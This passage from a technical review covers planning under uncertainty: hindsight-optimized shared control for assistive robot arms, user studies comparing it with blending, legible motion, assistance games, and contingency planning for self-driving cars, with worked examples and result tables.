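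For the same reason, the robot never acts just to gain information. Suppose it could ask which shelf the person wants, which would take 2 seconds and lower the true expected cost to 12. The approximation assumes that the goal will become known after the next step anyway, so it treats the question as only a 2-second delay and also estimates a cost of 12. Its estimate for driving left for one second is lower, at 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 12 = 10.8. The robot therefore drives left, makes the same kind of comparison a second later, and never asks. A designer who wants it to ask has to add the value of information separately.

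Javdani and colleagues consider this acceptable with a joystick because the person constantly supplies information. If the robot probed for more information, it could end up steering against the person.

### When the goals share a first move

When the gripper is far from every object, the remaining cost in this design falls steadily as the gripper gets closer to a goal. The robot's assistance is then the average of the directions to the goals, weighted by each goal's probability.

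Suppose a person wants one of two objects. The first is 30 degrees to the left of straight ahead and is the goal with probability 0.6. The second is 30 degrees to the right and is the goal with probability 0.4. A step of length 1 towards either object goes 0.866 forward and 0.5 to one side. The average of the two steps, weighted by probability, is 0.866 forward and 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1 left. If the objects are instead directly to the left and right, the average is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 left, with no forward movement.

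The robot can help strongly when both possible goals require moving forward. If the objects lie in opposite directions, moving towards one takes the robot away from the other, so it mostly leaves the steering to the person.

The next table shows how much closer the gripper gets to each object, per centimetre of movement, when the objects are 30 degrees to either side.

| Movement | Person wants left | Person wants right | Expected progress |
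|---|---|---|---|
| Along the averaged direction | 0.92 | 0.80 | **0.87** |
| Straight towards the left object | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Wait for more evidence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Moving in the averaged direction is a hedging action because it is best for neither object. Here it is only a little better than heading for the most probable object, while either movement is better than waiting by a much larger margin. A predict-then-act robot loses most when it waits to be confident about the goal before doing something that every goal requires.

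Averaging directions can also steer the robot into an obstacle between the goals, like the pillar in the earlier example. Javdani and colleagues' cost function doesn't include collisions, and they suggest that adding them might improve performance. The robot would then also need to compare whole routes, because repeatedly taking small steps in the average direction can lead it to a place from which neither goal is easy to reach.

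### Blending, and what counts as evidence

The standard predict-then-act method for shared control is blending, which Dragan and Srinivasa formalised in 2013. The robot picks the most probable goal, works out its own movement a towards it, and combines that with the person's input u:

αa + (1 − α)u.

The weight α rises with the robot's confidence. Besides starting late, this method can combine two good movements into a bad one. If the person steers left around a post while the robot steers right, an equal blend goes straight into the post. Javdani and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing the robot's movement after observing the person's, so that the calculation covers the combined effect of both movements.

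Both designs need a belief about the person's goal, and the robot's assistance can distort that belief. To save computation, many methods infer the goal using only the gripper's starting and current positions. This works if the person moved the gripper the whole way, but not if the robot did some of the moving.

Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.6 that the person wants the left object, and treats each centimetre of movement towards it as 1.5 times as likely if the person wants that object as if they don't. The person lets go of the joystick, and the robot moves the gripper 5 cm to the left. If the robot counts this movement as the person's, the odds that they want the left object rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × 1.5⁵, or about 11.4. The robot is now 92% confident, although the person has done nothing. It then helps more strongly, which produces more false evidence.

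The remedy is to update the belief from the joystick inputs alone, judging each input from the position where the person made it. In the example, the probability would then stay at 0.6. Fu and colleagues also use the joystick input, comparing it with the movement the robot would make for each goal.

The person's steering can still provide some feedback. In Javdani and colleagues' model, a goal becomes more probable when the gripper stays close to it. If the robot has moved the gripper close to the wrong goal, the person has to steer away to correct the robot's belief. If the person doesn't steer away, that is some evidence that the robot is right, but it is weak if the person is slow to react or is still working out what the robot is doing.

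### Three studies with people

#### Grasping

In the first study, 10 people with robotics experience used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup with a robot arm. They picked up each object once with hindsight assistance and once with blending. Hindsight assistance was faster (p = 0.006) and needed less joystick input (p = 0.021). Its advantage was larger on the trials that took longest with blending.

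However, participants felt less in control with hindsight assistance (p = 0.007). Their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight assistance), where 4 meant no preference. This leaning towards blending wasn't statistically significant. One participant got faster with practice but still disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own".

The recorded movements suggest why people disagreed. Some who preferred hindsight assistance let the robot do most of the work and corrected it only when necessary. One of them never gave input along one axis because the robot always moved along it towards all three objects. People who preferred blending often steered against the robot.

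#### Feeding

The second study used a harder task. Javdani and colleagues recruited 23 able-bodied people to place a fork above one of three bites of food, using a commercial assistive arm. The joystick controlled only two directions of movement at a time, so people had to switch between three modes. Each person tried hindsight assistance, blending, steering without help, and full automation, in which the robot chose the bite. The researchers excluded one person who hadn't understood the instructions. They also excluded another person's blending results because the robot's finger had broken.

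Hindsight assistance had a higher success rate than blending, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.0498), and a clearly shorter completion time (p < 0.001). People also ranked it above blending (p = 0.006). Eight of the 22 people never had to switch modes when using hindsight assistance. Blending wasn't significantly better than steering without help in success rate, completion time or number of mode switches.

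Blending helped for only 31% of the time on average, and the help began after 29.4 seconds, while people with hindsight assistance finished the whole task in an average of 18.5 seconds. The hardest part was turning the fork to point downwards, which every bite required near the start. People had usually done this themselves by the time blending began to help. In the grasping task, the gripper needed to turn only near the object, when blending was already helping. This may explain why people were happier with blending in that task.

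The automatic mode was the fastest, but people disliked having no choice of bite. Hindsight assistance had a slightly higher success rate than the automatic mode, but the difference was not significant. Some people used the joystick to correct small errors in the robot's estimate of where the food was. They had to work against the robot, which kept pulling the fork back to the wrong spot. Its belief represented uncertainty about which bite the person wanted, but not about exactly where each bite was.

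#### Wrapping gifts

In the third study, 28 people tied ribbons around four boxes while a robot stamped the boxes. The robot had to work on a different box from the person. If the robot predicts that the person is heading for either the green or the white box, it can start towards one of the other two before the person's choice is clear.

The hindsight robot kept updating its belief and changing course. A predict-then-act robot chose a box once it was 50% confident of the person's goal, then stopped watching until it finished stamping. A third robot followed a fixed random order.

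The hindsight robot's hand never came within 8 cm of the person's, while the predict-then-act robot's hand was that close 0.44% of the time (p = 0.027). People waited an average of 0.46 seconds with the hindsight robot and 1.62 seconds with the fixed order (p = 0.048), while predict-then-act didn't significantly reduce waiting compared with the fixed order. But the whole task took longer with the hindsight robot (65.9 seconds) than with predict-then-act (60.6) or the fixed order (58.6), which both used a motion planner that produced faster movements. Close contact lowered people's ratings, but the method had no significant effect on them.

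#### What the comparisons isolate

These studies are good evidence against waiting until the robot is confident of the goal when all the goals need the same help. They are weaker evidence that averaging over goals is better than following the best guess, because the systems they compared also differed in other ways. The blending system measured confidence by the distance to the nearest target position, not by the probability of the best guess, so it could stay inactive even when one goal was very probable. The predict-then-act robot in the wrapping study stopped watching the person after choosing a box.

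Another useful comparison would be a robot that always helps with the most probable goal from the start and keeps updating its guess. In the feeding task, it would probably have turned the fork just as early, since all three bites required the same turn. It should do worse when the goals require different first moves or when its guess keeps changing.

### Learning how much to help

Hindsight assistance needs a formula or model for the cost of reaching each goal. In BRACE, the controller described earlier, Farhadi and colleagues instead train a neural network to choose the weight α in the blend. The network also uses the distances to obstacles, and its reward depends on how well the task goes.

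In one study, 12 people steered a cursor past obstacles to a target. The robot's share of control averaged 0.28 at the start and rose to 0.74 as the goal became clearer.

| Method | Success rate | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 72.1% | 8.44 |
| Learned assistance without an explicit belief | 89.8% | 5.62 |
| Stepping in only when the robot's action seems better | 92.5% | 5.07 |
| Person sets the level of help | 86.8% | 4.5 |
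| BRACE | **98.3%** | **3.30** |

BRACE also had the highest success rate in a simulated task with a robot arm and three similar bins. It succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 74% and 68% for the two other automatic methods. A program simulated the person in that test.

The feeding study seems to contradict Farhadi and colleagues' claim that the best level of help falls as entropy rises, since people in the study most wanted help at the start, when the robot had the least information about their goal. But the designs differ in what changing α can do. BRACE uses the whole belief to decide how much to help, while a separate "expert" program, trained with rewards for approaching the nearest goal, chooses the direction. If that goal is wrong, the network can only reduce the help, not redirect the movement towards something all the goals have in common.

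Replacing BRACE's belief with equal probabilities for all goals raised the completion time from 3.12 to 3.96 seconds and lowered the success rate. The belief is therefore useful, but this test doesn't show how much of the benefit would remain if the network received only the most probable goal and its probability. Farhadi and colleagues also didn't compare BRACE with hindsight assistance.

Training the belief and the controller together had a larger effect. The success rate was 81.5% when the belief was trained only to predict goals, and 94.9% when the controller's results were also used to adjust it. According to Farhadi and colleagues, the original probabilities could be well calibrated and still lead the controller to help at the wrong moments. But the adjusted probabilities may no longer match observed frequencies, so an engineer would have to test them again before using them in a planner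 with different costs.

### Motion that shows the robot's belief

A person who can't tell which goal the robot has inferred has to keep steering in case it is wrong. In the BRACE study, a screen highlighted the inferred goal. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the robot's movement to convey the same information.

If a tissue and a cup are close together, the shortest paths to them look much alike, so the person can't tell which one the robot is heading for. Liu and colleagues score each possible movement by how probable it would be from a person who wanted the inferred object, compared with one who wanted the most easily confused alternative. The robot then balances this score, called legibility, against progress towards the object.

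In a simulation, 20 people steered towards one of two nearby targets and answered questions halfway. With ordinary assistance, they identified the robot's inferred goal in 54% of trials, little better than guessing. With legible assistance, this rose to 96%, and to 99% when legibility had twice the weight. Some people found the stronger setting too assertive.

In a second study, 15 people used a real robot arm to reach one of two boxes 8 cm apart. Legible movement reduced their joystick effort by 27%, but the task took 12% longer (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9). Their ratings of how intuitively the robot behaved rose from 5.1 to 8.3 out of 10.

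Legibility conflicts with moving towards several goals at once. In the earlier example with objects 30 degrees to each side, a robot might show that it had inferred the left object by heading 45 degrees left. It would then make 0.97 cm of progress per centimetre if it was right and 0.26 if it was wrong, for an average of 0.68 instead of 0.87. The clearer motion is worth the lost progress only if it leads the person to correct a mistake sooner or to stop steering when the robot doesn't need it.

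The robot still helps with only the most probable goal. If the person lets go of the joystick, it takes full control, whatever its confidence. Someone who pauses to think could therefore set it moving towards an object only slightly more probable than the other. Liu and colleagues didn't test cases where the robot was confident but wrong, and they warn that people might find it harder to ignore a mistaken belief when the robot expresses it forcefully.

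### Goals that aren't on a fixed list

All these methods need a list of goals. Fu and colleagues' system, described earlier, uses a language model to propose new goals as the task goes on. The researchers treat this as a particle filter, which represents a belief as a changing set of weighted guesses. Once a person has opened the oven, for example, the system can drop "open the oven" and add "put food in the oven".

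The system decides how many goals to keep by prompting the language model repeatedly and grouping answers that mean the same thing. It stops when at most 5% of the answers so far have appeared only once. For example, if only one of 20 answers has no match, the system estimates a 95% chance that the next answer will repeat a known goal. It then discards the goals that appeared only once and weights the others by how often they appeared. The starting probabilities therefore reflect how often the language model produces each goal, which may not match how often a particular person wants it.

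Despite this flexible list, the system is still predict-then-act. It helps only when one goal has a probability above 0.8, and then gives the robot's movement a weight of 0.1 so the person can easily override it. Hindsight assistance would be difficult to add because the short program that the language model writes to carry out each goal gives the robot's next movement, not the total remaining cost.

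### When the person adapts to the robot

Javdani and colleagues assume that people steer as if the robot weren't helping, but some participants in their own grasping study learned to let the robot do most of the work. Assistance games drop this assumption. *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines an assistance game as a game in which a person and an assistant act to maximise the same reward. Only the person knows the reward, so some of the person's actions may be worth taking because they help the assistant infer it.

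Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example in which a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. Only the person knows which shape it is. For shape A, the person's next block has to go at the side. For shape B, it can go at the side or on top, and the robot then completes the shape by putting its block in the other place.

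Suppose the robot initially gives A a probability of 0.25 and assumes that people act as if they were alone. A person who wants B would then choose either place equally often, so a block at the side is twice as likely if the person wants A. After seeing a block at the side, the robot raises the probability of A to only 0.4, so it completes B. A block on top would rule out A. A person who wants A therefore cannot get it, and this is true whenever the initial probability of A is below one third.

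Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot assumes that people consider how it will interpret their moves. A person who wants B can remove all doubt by placing a block on top, so a person who places one at the side must want A. If people behave this way, the robot learns the goal in one move, and uncertainty disappears after the next step, as the hindsight approximation assumes. For a class of such tasks, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that planning one step ahead gives the best strategy for the whole task.

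This robot can do worse than the simpler one because people may not be signalling. If everyone who wants B still chooses a place at random, it builds the wrong shape in 0.75 × 0.5 = 37.5% of tasks, whereas the simpler robot always builds B and is wrong in only 25%. This robot does better once more than a third of the people who want B place the block on top deliberately. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that its approach also gives people more control over the result, even when its model of them is inaccurate. A person who understands this robot can always get the shape they want, including A, which the simpler robot never builds.

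People could learn such signals through practice. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for the person and the assistant to each learn a nearly optimal strategy over repeated interactions. But the methods specify how both should learn, and a person with a joystick may learn differently.

Large tasks can also have too many possible goals for a robot to calculate the remaining cost of each one and take the average. *AssistanceZero* counts Javdani and colleagues' earlier work among the small-scale assistance games, which had about ten possible goals or fewer. The test environment in *AssistanceZero* has around 10⁴⁰⁰.

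## Driving when other people's next moves are uncertain

Suppose a self-driving car is about to pass a slower car in the next lane, and the slower car may cut in ahead of it. If the planner prepares only for the most probable future, in which the slower car keeps its lane, the self-driving car holds its speed and may have to brake hard if the slower car cuts in. If the planner looks for one path that is safe throughout both futures, the self-driving car stays back even if the other driver never moves over.

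A contingency plan postpones the choice. It starts with one path that is acceptable in every plausible future, then splits into a separate branch for each. Here the car could ease off the accelerator for a second, then either pass or drop back. The branching time is the moment when the plan splits.

A review by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, gives the usual formulation. The planner minimises

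Σ w(b) J(b),

where the sum runs over the branches b, J(b) is the total cost of following branch b, and w(b) is its weight, which can be its predicted probability. Each branch must be safe in its own future. All the branches must also use the same controls until the car has enough information to tell the futures apart. Without that second condition, the planner could pick a different first move for each future, although it doesn't yet know which one it is in. The car carries out only the start of the shared path before it plans again with new observations.

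This is simpler than solving a full POMDP, because the planner usually assumes the uncertainty disappears at the branching time instead of working out how each observation will change its belief. Hindsight optimization goes further and assumes it disappears after the next step.

### What a second of delay is worth

Suppose the arm on the bench can move slowly for the first second, which is safe, has a cost of 1 and reveals the person's intention. The arm then speeds up if the person is staying clear, or stops at a further cost of 8 if the person is crossing.

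| Plan | Person stays clear | Person crosses | Expected cost at p = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Stop | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Slow down throughout | 3 | 20 | 4.7 |
| Start slowly, then proceed or stop | 1 | 9 | **1.8** |

The contingency plan has an expected cost of 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.8 seconds, which is 2.9 seconds less than slowing down throughout. Its worst-case cost, 9 seconds, is nearly as low as that of stopping. It has the lowest expected cost of the four plans whenever the probability of a crossing is between about 1.1% and 87.5%.

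The gain shrinks if the first second reveals less. If it reveals the intention only half the time, and the arm otherwise continues slowly, the expected cost is 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 4.7 = 3.25. If it reveals nothing, the arm moves slowly throughout and the gain disappears. An arm that stood still for the first second would then do worse, with an expected cost of 5.7, because it would have lost a second without gaining any information. Standing still is worthwhile only if it reveals the intention more than about 26% of the time.

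A planner that keeps a second option open can still do poorly if the path it follows before choosing ignores the cost of that option. *Interaction and Decision Making-aware Motion Planning using Branch Model Predictive Control* (2023) simulates a car approaching a traffic light that may be red. One planner drove as if the light were green but kept a way to stop. Another balanced the costs of both outcomes and slowed early so that it could stop comfortably. The two did about equally well when a red light was unlikely, but the second did better when a red light was more likely.

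Separate branches are one way to make a planner wait. *Deferred-Decision Trajectory Optimization* (2025) describes earlier work that made the planner wait by deliberately using a different cost function, which implicitly accounted for the information the robot would gain later.

### Choosing the branching time

A car's braking distance limits how long it can wait before deciding whether to stop. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second, is 45 metres from a point where another car may cross its path, and can brake at 6 m/s². It needs 18.75 metres to stop, so it has to decide within 1.75 seconds. At 10 metres per second, it would need only 8.3 metres to stop and would have almost 3.7 seconds to decide. Slowing down early therefore gives the planner more time to find out what the other driver will do.

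*Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) presents a planner that calculates such a limit as it drives and estimates how long it should postpone the decision. If the estimate exceeds the limit, the planner tries a backup route for the same future. If that doesn't help, it branches at the limit.

A plan that branches too early relies on knowledge the car won't have yet, while one that branches too late makes the car allow for futures it could already have ruled out. *RACP* (2024) tested different branching times in simulations of overtaking and of a T-junction, comparing each with a planner that knew the other person's true intention. The car was less cautious than this planner and took more risk when it branched early, and was more cautious when it branched late. Branching near the middle of the planning period came closest to the fully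 informed planner.

A car can also react only after it detects the other driver's move. Zheng and colleagues point out that this fails if by then no braking or steering can prevent a collision.

### Five ways to weigh the possible futures

In *Beyond Waypoint Regression*, Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues (2026) compared several rules for combining a path's costs across different futures. Their planner works from camera images. It generates 512 three-second paths that the car could physically follow, and predicts six futures for the surrounding traffic, each with a probability. A neural network gives every path a cost between 0 and 100 for each future and time step. The planner combines these costs across the futures, averages them over time, blends similar low-cost paths and picks the best result.

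The rule they recommend uses the highest cost in any possible future for the first second, and the probability-weighted average cost after that. They tested it on nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 recorded driving scenes. The table gives the percentage of plans that led to a collision within one, two and three seconds, the average of those three percentages, and the plans' average distance from the human driver's path.

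| Rule | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | Average | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable future only | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.87 |
| Weighted by probability | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Worst case throughout | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Equal weights | **0.00** | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.85 |
| Worst case for 1 s, then weighted by probability | **0.00** | **0.02** | **0.18** | **0.07** | **0.71** |

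They also varied the length of the worst-case period. At zero seconds, the rule is the same as probability weighting, and at three seconds, it is the same as planning for the worst case throughout.

| Worst-case period | Average collision rate | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.17% | 0.88 |
| 1 s | **0.07%** | **0.71** |
| 2 s | 0.13% | 0.76 |
| 3 s | 0.19% | 0.86 |

A short period of caution gave the best results in this test, and extending it made them worse. But the recommended rule uses only the timing of a contingency plan. It scores each path as a whole, so the car can't change how it continues depending on which future occurs. The comparison therefore measures how the weighting of futures affected the choice of path, not how much a car gains by deciding later.

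These percentages represent few collisions. The test drives last about 50 minutes in total, and the planner makes two plans a second, or roughly 6,000 plans. At three seconds, following the most probable future and weighting by probability differ by about one colliding plan, while the recommended rule produces about ten fewer colliding plans than probability weighting. Plans made half a second apart also cover much of the same driving, so they aren't independent tests, and the paper reports no repeated runs or error bars.

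The result also depends on how the network is trained. The network learns by correcting cases in which it ranks a bad path too close to the human driver's. Training on only the worst such case in each scene, instead of the average of the 32 worst, raised the recommended rule's collision rate from 0.07% to 0.13%, no better than equal weights. The combination rule is part of the training, so the differences in the first table may partly reflect what the network learned under each rule.

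During training, the planner has to judge which paths would collide. When it judged this from several predicted futures, the collision rate was 0.07%, compared with 0.12% or 0.13%, depending on the table, when it used only the most probable future. When the network corrected only the worst case in each scene, the order reversed, with a rate of 0.13% using several futures and 0.08% using only the most probable one.

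### Why probability weighting gained so little

If the probabilities and costs are right, weighting each possible outcome by its probability gives the lowest expected cost, but in this test it barely beat following the single most probable guess. Abouelazm and colleagues did not test why, so the explanations here are interpretation.

One possibility is that the upper limit on costs, like the caps on injury costs, makes unlikely but severe collisions count for too little in a weighted average. A worst-case rule is less affected because it counts the full cost of 100 however unlikely the collision is.

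Costs below the limit may also be wrong. The network learned them by ranking paths, with larger gaps for paths that collide or leave the road. They show which path is preferable, but a cost of 80 doesn't necessarily mean twice as much harm as a cost of 40, so a weighted average of the costs isn't an expected harm.

Another possible explanation is that the network's probabilities are inaccurate. If the network gives a probability of 1% to a future that happens 10% of the time, the planner gives that future a tenth of the weight it should have. With equal weights, its weight would be one sixth. The lower collision rate with equal weights fits this explanation, but it also fits the first explanation, because extra weight on rare futures partly offsets a limit on their costs. To tell the two apart, an experimenter could recalibrate the probabilities without changing the costs, and then raise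 the limit without changing the probabilities.

Neither explanation accounts for the poor result of the worst-case rule, because that rule ignores the probabilities and gives dangerous futures the most influence. Two or three seconds ahead, almost every path may look bad in at least one future, so the highest cost no longer separates good paths from bad ones. The other cars also follow their recorded paths without reacting, so a car that brakes more than the human driver did could be counted as hit by a car behind that would have slowed down in real traffic.

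### Tests in which the planner drives

The nuScenes test is open-loop, meaning it scores each plan against a recording without letting the car follow it. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) points out that such tests can't show how errors build up. In a closed-loop test, the car follows its own plans, so an early mistake affects what happens next.

Zhong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *CoPlanner*, tested a contingency method in closed loop on nuPlan, a simulator that runs for 15 seconds from recorded traffic. Their planner generates three shared segments of four seconds each, discards any that fail a check for safety, comfort and progress, and adds three possible continuations to each remaining segment. It then chooses the path with the best average score across the continuations. If no shared segment passes, the car makes an emergency stop.

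The next table compares this method with two simpler versions that score the plan over a single period, without averaging over several futures. It covers 1,118 situations in which the other cars react to the simulated car. All scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Scoring method | Overall | Avoiding collisions | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score over 4 s | 92.95 | 98.21 | 92.67 |
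| Single score over 8 s | 91.97 | **98.73** | 89.04 |
| Average over several futures, 8 s | **93.13** | 98.26 | **94.28** |

Looking further ahead without averaging over several futures made the car safer but less comfortable, because it braked early for distant events that might not happen. Averaging over several futures restored comfort but lost most of the improvement in safety. The version that averages scored only 0.18 points higher overall than the four-second version, which is weak evidence for contingency planning.

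Generating the shared segment and the continuations separately made a larger difference, raising the overall score from 75.30 to 79.00 without a final step that refines the path. With that step, CoPlanner scored 93.13 in the 1,118 situations, slightly above the best competing planner's 92.90. But in a set of harder situations, also with reactive traffic, it scored 78.59, below the best competitor's 82.00.

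CoPlanner gives all its sampled futures equal weight and always branches after four seconds. Zhong and colleagues name both as limitations and plan to weight the futures by likelihood or risk and to adapt the branching time. They also warn that the planner can fail if none of its sampled futures is feasible.

In *CogDrive*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a planner closer to the textbook design. It computes a shared path that must be safe under every predicted behaviour, followed by a separate branch for each behaviour. The shared path lasts longer than the interval between plans, so the car always receives new observations before it has to choose a branch.

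CogDrive starts its search from a probability-weighted average of the car's predicted paths. As with the two ways around the pillar, this average can run between two good paths. Later steps try small variations and enforce a minimum distance from other vehicles, but a search that starts from such an average may still have trouble reaching either good path.

Most of the evidence for CogDrive concerns prediction. On one large collection of recorded drives, 12% of its predictions ended more than 2 metres from the true position, the lowest share among six methods. The paper illustrates closed-loop driving with one intersection crossing. The simulated car slows gently while it is unclear whether an oncoming car will yield, then speeds up once yielding looks likely. But the oncoming car replays a recorded drive, so it would have yielded whatever the simulated car did. The example shows that the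 method can produce sensible behaviour, but it doesn't measure how often the method prevents a crash.

### Guarantees, caution and computing time

A contingency plan can guarantee safety only in the futures it includes. If another road user does something the plan has no branch for, such as crossing away from a crosswalk, as the pedestrian in Tempe did, the guarantee doesn't apply. The guarantee also ends with the planning period, unless each branch finishes in a state from which the car can remain safe, such as standing still in a suitable place. Zheng and colleagues describe how to add that requirement, but the guarantee still depends on an accurate model of the car and its surroundings.

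In this formulation of contingency planning, the probabilities of the predicted futures affect the costs but not the safety conditions. A future therefore restricts the shared path as much at a probability of 0.1% as at 50%. Including more futures strengthens the safety guarantee but can bring back the excessive caution that contingency planning is meant to avoid. If the planner includes too few, the car may be unprepared for a rare and dangerous move.

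Zheng and colleagues mention that a planner could treat a driver's intention as settled once its probability passes a threshold, such as 0.95. From then on, the planner would be back to predict-then-act. In the bench example, a 95% probability of "clear" would not be enough for the arm to proceed at full speed.

The review recommends combining contingency planning with a fast safety filter that, like the shield described earlier, overrides the planner when necessary. The filter checks the car's commands more often than the planner can update its plan. Because the planner prepares for several futures, the filter should need to intervene less often.

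Computing time also limits the number of branches. If each of five nearby cars can do one of three things, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible futures. If each car can choose a second time, there are 59,049. Planners therefore drop some futures, and a planner that drops the least probable ones may lose the one that should make its car slow down. Ranking futures by probability multiplied by potential harm would be safer.

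A car can compute contingency plans fast enough for driving if the number of branches is limited. Zheng and colleagues cite recent methods that take tens of milliseconds in dense traffic with blocked views, both in simulation and on physical test vehicles. These methods divide the problem into parts that a computer can solve in parallel, but their speed depends on careful tuning. These results don't show that the plans reduce crashes on public roads. Zhong and colleagues list real-world tests of CoPlanner as future work.
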